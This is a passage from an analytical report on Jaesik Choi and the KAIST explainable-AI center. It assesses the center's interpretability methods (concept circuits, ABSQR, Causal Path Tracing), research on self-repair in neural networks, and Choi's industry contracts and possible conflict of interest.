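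Choi could reply by pointing to the phrase "appropriately trust", which appears in both his greeting and DARPA's goal. It means that a good explanation should also make people doubt a wrong answer. That is a fair standard, and checking whether an explanation meets it requires tests with people. In the 2025 talk, he lists three measures for ranking explanations: correctness (whether the explanation matches the model), continuity (whether it stays similar for similar inputs) and compactness (whether it is short). An explanation could score well on all three without helping anyone catch a mistake.

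*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2024), a manifesto that Choi co-wrote, acknowledges much of this. Luca Longo led the group of 19 authors, and the paper won a best paper award in December 2025. It lists 27 open problems in nine groups, including one on how to evaluate explanations and another on how to limit the harm they can do. It presents explainable AI as a field with practical benefits and much unfinished work, which is a more cautious position than the conclusion of the 2020 talk. With so many co-authors, Choi may not hold every view in it.

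### Policy posts and wider risks

Choi has recently taken part in broader discussions of trustworthy AI. *Human-Centric AI* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2025), the outline of a workshop held in November 2025, refers to an "urgent need for clear governance frameworks" and includes fairness and privacy alongside explainability. In July 2026, he co-organized another workshop, "Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts As Trustworthy?", at a major machine learning conference.

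He joined the National AI Strategy Committee in the same month as the first workshop, and also became head of its manufacturing task force. The committee had started work in September 2025. Its February 2026 action plan aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and the use of AI in industry is one of the plan's twelve areas. Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026) reports that a second term began at the end of August with a new permanent deputy chair. No public statement by Choi as a committee member has been found.

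In June 2025, a few months before he joined, he said in Asia Economy's *From Mass Production to the Era of AI-driven Ultra-Precision* that small manufacturers could not adopt AI on their own. He proposed that the government or trade associations set up shared data platforms or offer cheap subscriptions to AI tools. He also said that skilled factory workers, not AI, "should be the main players". That fits with wanting AI to give reasons to the people who use it, but he did not mention explainability in the interview.

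Choi takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI in the slides of his three talks. The 2025 slides show the title of "Core Views on AI Safety", an essay by the AI company Anthropic that discusses such risks. The title appears in a series of slides on the history of looking inside neural networks, so Choi probably included the essay for its place in that history.

In that talk, Choi uses none of the crash, COMPAS or GDPR material from the earlier ones. He ends with research questions about large language models, asking whether researchers can find the internal units that behave "badly", control them, and correct them without human labels. His example of bad behavior is "making artifacts", meaning visible or audible flaws in what a model generates.

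## How has his agenda shaped the center's research?

The center works mostly on problems Choi has talked about since 2017. It develops explanations for banks and hospitals, software that adds explanations to existing models and, increasingly, ways to trace what happens inside a neural network.

It is harder to tell which results belong to the center, because Choi also runs a research group at KAIST, the Statistical Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL). KAIST lists the center on its website as one of the lab's seven current projects. When the KAIST XAI Center held a tutorial series in December 2025, seven of the eleven speakers came from SAIL and only one, the research professor Nari Kim, spoke under the center's name. Funding is a better guide. The ministry's "plug-and-play" grant, the center's main project, helped pay for two of the three results below, the concept circuits and the KakaoBank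 method. Both papers had students from Choi's lab among their lead authors.

### Hospitals, banks and weather

KAIST says the center focuses mainly on medicine and finance because both gain a lot from AI but face high risks if nobody can explain it. The lab's financial work includes models that adapt to changing regulations, such as the Basel Accords on bank capital. In medicine, the lab is developing a system that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients and shows doctors which risk factors they can change. This is a sensible use of explanation, since a doctor can adjust a drug dose but not a patient's age.

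The center has produced less research in medicine than in finance, though. Choi's April 2025 CV includes a master's thesis on predicting kidney injury, but no paper on diagnosing or treating patients.

Later, between May 2022 and December 2024, South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences gave Choi 712 million won for work on explainable weather forecasting. KAIST describes explanations based on user experiments and an interface designed for forecasters. Forecasters soon find out whether it rained, so forecasting is a good setting for testing whether explanations help people spot bad predictions. A newer project, an AI agent for forecasters, aims mainly to help them make better decisions, which should also reduce their workload.

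### Explanations for models already in use

PnPXAI, the center's plug-and-play tool, has to identify the type of model first because some explanation methods work only on certain types. SHAP and LIME, two popular ways of computing input attributions, need only a model's inputs and outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward through a neural network's layers, so a bank can't apply it to decision trees.

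Explanation methods that work on any model tend to be slow. In the earlier loan example, the bank replaced a missed payment with a clean record and ran the network again. Income has no obvious "clean" value, so methods like SHAP substitute values from a reference case, called a baseline, and average the results over many baselines. KAIST says accurate explanations have required hundreds or thousands of baselines. The model has to run again for each one, which is a problem if a customer is waiting.

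Choi's team and KakaoBank, an online bank, announced a faster method called ABSQR ("Amortized Baseline Selection via Rank-Revealing QR") in December 2025. It works because many baselines give redundant information. For example, if the model's outputs with customer C as the baseline always fall halfway between its outputs with A and with B, the bank can calculate the outputs for C without running the model.

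ABSQR has two stages:

1. The researchers put the model's outputs in a matrix with a column for each baseline. A singular value decomposition shows how many independent patterns the matrix contains. A second technique, rank-revealing QR, then picks a few actual baselines from which the rest can be approximated.
2. They group similar cases in advance and store the weights that the chosen baselines should have in each group. For a new customer, the system finds a matching group and reuses its weights.

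On standard datasets from areas such as finance and marketing, ABSQR was on average 8.5 times faster than existing algorithms that used every baseline, and at most just over 11 times faster. At best, it kept 93.5% of the slower method's explanation accuracy.

The comparison also favors ABSQR. A bank that needs faster results could use a small random sample of baselines, so it would be more useful to compare ABSQR's selection with a random one at the same speed. Because ABSQR is measured against the slower method, it would probably repeat any mistakes that method makes about the model.

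Even so, this work is the center's clearest response to a practical need. KakaoBank researchers co-wrote the paper, and Youngjin Park of KAIST, one of its four lead authors, presented the method at the tutorials as a tool for regulated industries. But Rudin's objection fully applies here, since an interpretable model of loan data would not need a faster explanation method.

### From inputs to inner workings

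Choi's group moved gradually from input attribution to the inner workings of models. Choi lists four papers on attribution from 2020 to 2023, and the KakaoBank method belongs to the same line of work. By 2021, he and his students were also looking inside image generators for the units that caused visible flaws, and correcting them. A project on finding bugs in deep networks has since extended that work to other types of model.

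By December 2025, language models featured heavily in the center's teaching. Two of the five days of tutorials dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network cause its behavior. Kim introduced sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, and "model diffing", which compares the internals of two models. Another talk was named after a 2025 Anthropic paper, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model". On this subject, the center follows the wider field at least as much as it leads it.

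The group's own work includes a method for finding circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a neural network that together carry out one function. KAIST's *How Does AI Think?* (2025) gives the example of a cat's ear, which a network might recognize by combining neurons for outlines, triangles and fur color. The group's method, described in *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025), searches for such combinations automatically, starting from a single picture.

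They begin with neurons whose response to the picture is in the top 1% of their responses across the dataset. Each of these neurons is the root of a possible circuit. To find the next neurons in the circuit, the method computes two scores.

The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures how much each neuron in the next layer depends on a root neuron. The researchers set the root neuron to zero and record how far each neuron in the next layer falls. If one falls from 10 to 4, another from 5 to 3, and a third rises, the drops are 6, 2 and 0, since a rise counts as zero. Dividing each drop by the total of 8 gives scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The method keeps only exceptionally high scores.

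Two neurons can depend on each other without responding to the same kind of thing, so the Semantic Flow Score compares the images that activate them most. If 6 of the root neuron's top 20 images are also among the other neuron's top 20, the score is 0.3. The method keeps neurons that score above the average for their layer. It then repeats both steps from the new neurons until it finds no more connections. For a photo of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones that seemed to represent sky, flags and a clock.

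Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by switching off the neurons in them and measuring the change in the network's output scores on 100 photos. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the average score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of neurons outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. The effect was weaker in MobileNetV3, a smaller network, where switching off the circuits lowered the score from 17.34 to 12.95.

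KAIST's conclusion that the experiment "directly demonstrated" that a circuit recognizes its concept goes too far. The method starts from the neurons that respond most strongly to the picture, so removing them should do more damage than removing others, even if the connections between them are wrong. To show that a circuit represents flags, the researchers would need to remove it and find that the network got worse at recognizing flags but not clocks.

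They tested the connections separately in the last block of ResNet50. Removing the highest-scoring connections first made the network worse, and adding them first made it better. An older method that finds one circuit per picture had slightly steeper curves, but it doesn't separate the sky from the flags.

In a survey of 33 people, over 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and varied concepts than a rival method. The average rating for relevance to the picture was 3.65 out of 5. But people can find an explanation convincing even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several kinds of method produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained values. Running the circuit search on an untrained network would be a useful check for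 this problem.

In the most practical example, ResNet50 classified a photo of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues found one circuit related to soccer balls and another related to the dog. Either switching off the soccer ball circuit or doubling the activity of the dog circuit raised the score for the correct answer. This is only one case, but it is the kind of lead a developer could follow up. The researchers also acknowledge that some connections are hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

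### Causal Path Tracing and self-repair

Switching off part of a network can also be misleading, because other parts may compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. If either of two paths through a language model can produce the answer "Paris", blocking one leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who blocks one path at a time will conclude that neither matters, although blocking both would change the answer.

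Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three components are mainly responsible for writing the name, but removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28 because eight others compensate.

Choi's team designed Causal Path Tracing to address this problem. KAIST announced the method on December 8, 2026, after NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the work. Won Jo, a doctoral student in Choi's lab, had presented it at the center's tutorials a year earlier. The method is for transformers, the type of network behind language models and many image classifiers. Transformers repeatedly pick out features, process them and pass them on. 김 (2026), in *KAIST, AI 판단 '경로' 추적 기술 개발...AI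 오답 줄이는 기반 마련*, calls this flow of computation a path.

The search starts from the model's answer and works back toward the input, looking at how paths interact instead of scoring each one separately. According to 구 (2026), in *AI는 왜 엉뚱한 답을 할까”…KAIST, ‘판단 경로’ 찾았다*, the researchers use two tests:

- They change a path and see whether the model's decision changes.
- They remove the influence of all other paths and see whether the decision stays the same.

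Both are necessary. In the "Paris" example, either path alone would preserve the answer, so changing just one would have no effect. An explanation that named only one path would be true but incomplete. The team also looks for smaller combinations of paths that give the same decision, which reduces the computation.

With only the selected paths left, language models kept their original decision in 98.1% of cases on average, and image models in 96.4%. Both figures were higher than those of the other methods the team compared. They measure how often the decision stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. If a classifier calls the schipperke a soccer ball, a path that preserves "soccer ball" counts as a success. This suits a test of faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong decision should reproduce that decision.

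The figures are hard to judge because 구 does not report the size of the paths. Keeping nine-tenths of a network would preserve most decisions, but preserving them with a hundredth of it would be impressive.

In another experiment, which is more convincing than the one on concept circuits, the team found shared paths that image models used for dogs, birds, clothing or vehicles. When they disabled one of these paths, accuracy fell selectively for the related objects. Choi hopes to use the method to find and correct the causes of errors and to cut unnecessary computation. The team still has to test it on larger and more complex models before it is of practical use.

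### Other explanations of self-repair

Gong and colleagues remove the components already known to matter and then look for others whose importance has grown. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a known backup above another component 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Unlike Causal Path Tracing, their method needs the main components as a starting point, but it finds the backups directly. An engineer who disables a path to correct an error would want to know about the backups, because one could bring the error back.

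Other work suggests that a model may have several complete routes to the same answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for small sets of components that can each produce a prediction. It reports success on 89% of predictions when the search began with components the model was known to need, and on 85% when it began with random ones. The two resulting sets had an overlap of 0.31 (the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either set). *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also describes alternative minimal paths for recalling the same fact. Finding one path that preserves the decision therefore doesn't rule out others.

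Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups take over at all. They argue that many of these components are counterweights, which constantly oppose the main signal. Suppose the main component adds 10 to an answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 4 in response, for a total of 6. Removing the main component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The smaller drop makes it look as if a backup has taken over.

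Ahmad and colleagues tested this by gradually weakening the main signal in four language models as they judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should respond suddenly, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of 81 internal directions, 68 fit the proportional pattern, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues also studied, seven of the ten components the test could reach fit the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, though the main experiment covered only one simple task.

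If they are right, the 98.1% figure needs to be interpreted with some care. Removing everything outside the selected paths may also remove influences that worked against the answer, making the decision easier to preserve. Success rates for the test in which the researchers change a path would therefore be better evidence of whether that path causes the decision.

### Industrial contracts and INEEJI

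Choi worked with manufacturers before he worked on explainable AI. His CV lists a contract with Doosan Heavy Industry from January 2015. The steelmaker POSCO followed in June 2016 with a contract to analyze steelmaking data. Its five contracts up to March 2022 were worth 908 million won, and he was also POSCO Steel Professor from 2017 to 2020. Samsung Electronics has given him seven contracts, and his share of them was just over a billion won. He sat on Samsung's Future Technology Committee from 2019 to 2021 and briefly advised its research institute.

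The first company contract on Choi's CV with "explainable" in its title dates from December 2019, more than two years after the center opened. The table lists the contracts up to April 2025 whose titles mention explaining or explainable AI.

| Company | Start | Subject | Million won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEB Hana Bank | December 2019 | Late payment of company loans | 79 |
| POSCO | April 2021 | Ventilation of a blast furnace | 95 |
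| Samsung Electronics | June 2021 | Speech recognition | 100 |
| NAVER | July 2021 | Creative content and transformer decisions | Not stated |
| Samsung Electronics | December 2021 | Separating the features a model learns | 200 |
| Hyundai Motors | May 2022 | Energy prediction | 102 |
| Samsung Electronics | September 2023 | Synthesized sound | 100 |
| Kakao Bank | November 2023 | Explanation algorithms for finance | 90 |

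The stated amounts add up to 766 million won, less than 3% of what the ministry has put into the center's two main projects. Companies probably influence the research more through the problems and data they bring than through their money.

Some of those problems have been good ones. The lab worked for Hyundai on attributions that account for interactions between inputs, which the crude method missed in the loan example. It also worked for Samsung on correcting mispronunciations in synthetic speech by changing a model's internal activity, without retraining the model. Listeners can hear whether such a correction worked, so this is a tougher test than asking people whether a diagram looks reasonable.

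Choi's own company, INEEJI, gives him another route into factories. Its office is in the same Seongnam building as his KAIST office, and its director of engineering is a former postdoctoral researcher in his group. Choi lists both his KAIST and INEEJI affiliations on the concept-circuit paper.

Through his company, he learns what happens when plant operators have to use these systems. But the company does better when buyers and regulators want explanations, and his earning money from it is a concern because he also directs the country's main public center on explainable AI and advises the government on AI. Nothing on the public record suggests misconduct, and many engineering professors run companies.

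The conflict of interest matters most in the choice of research questions. A finding that a simple, readable model works just as well, or that operators make equally good decisions without explanations, would be useful to the public but bad for INEEJI's business. None of the three main results here includes such a comparison. Explainable AI research often omits these comparisons, so the company may not be the reason, but researchers without a commercial stake would be better placed to make them.
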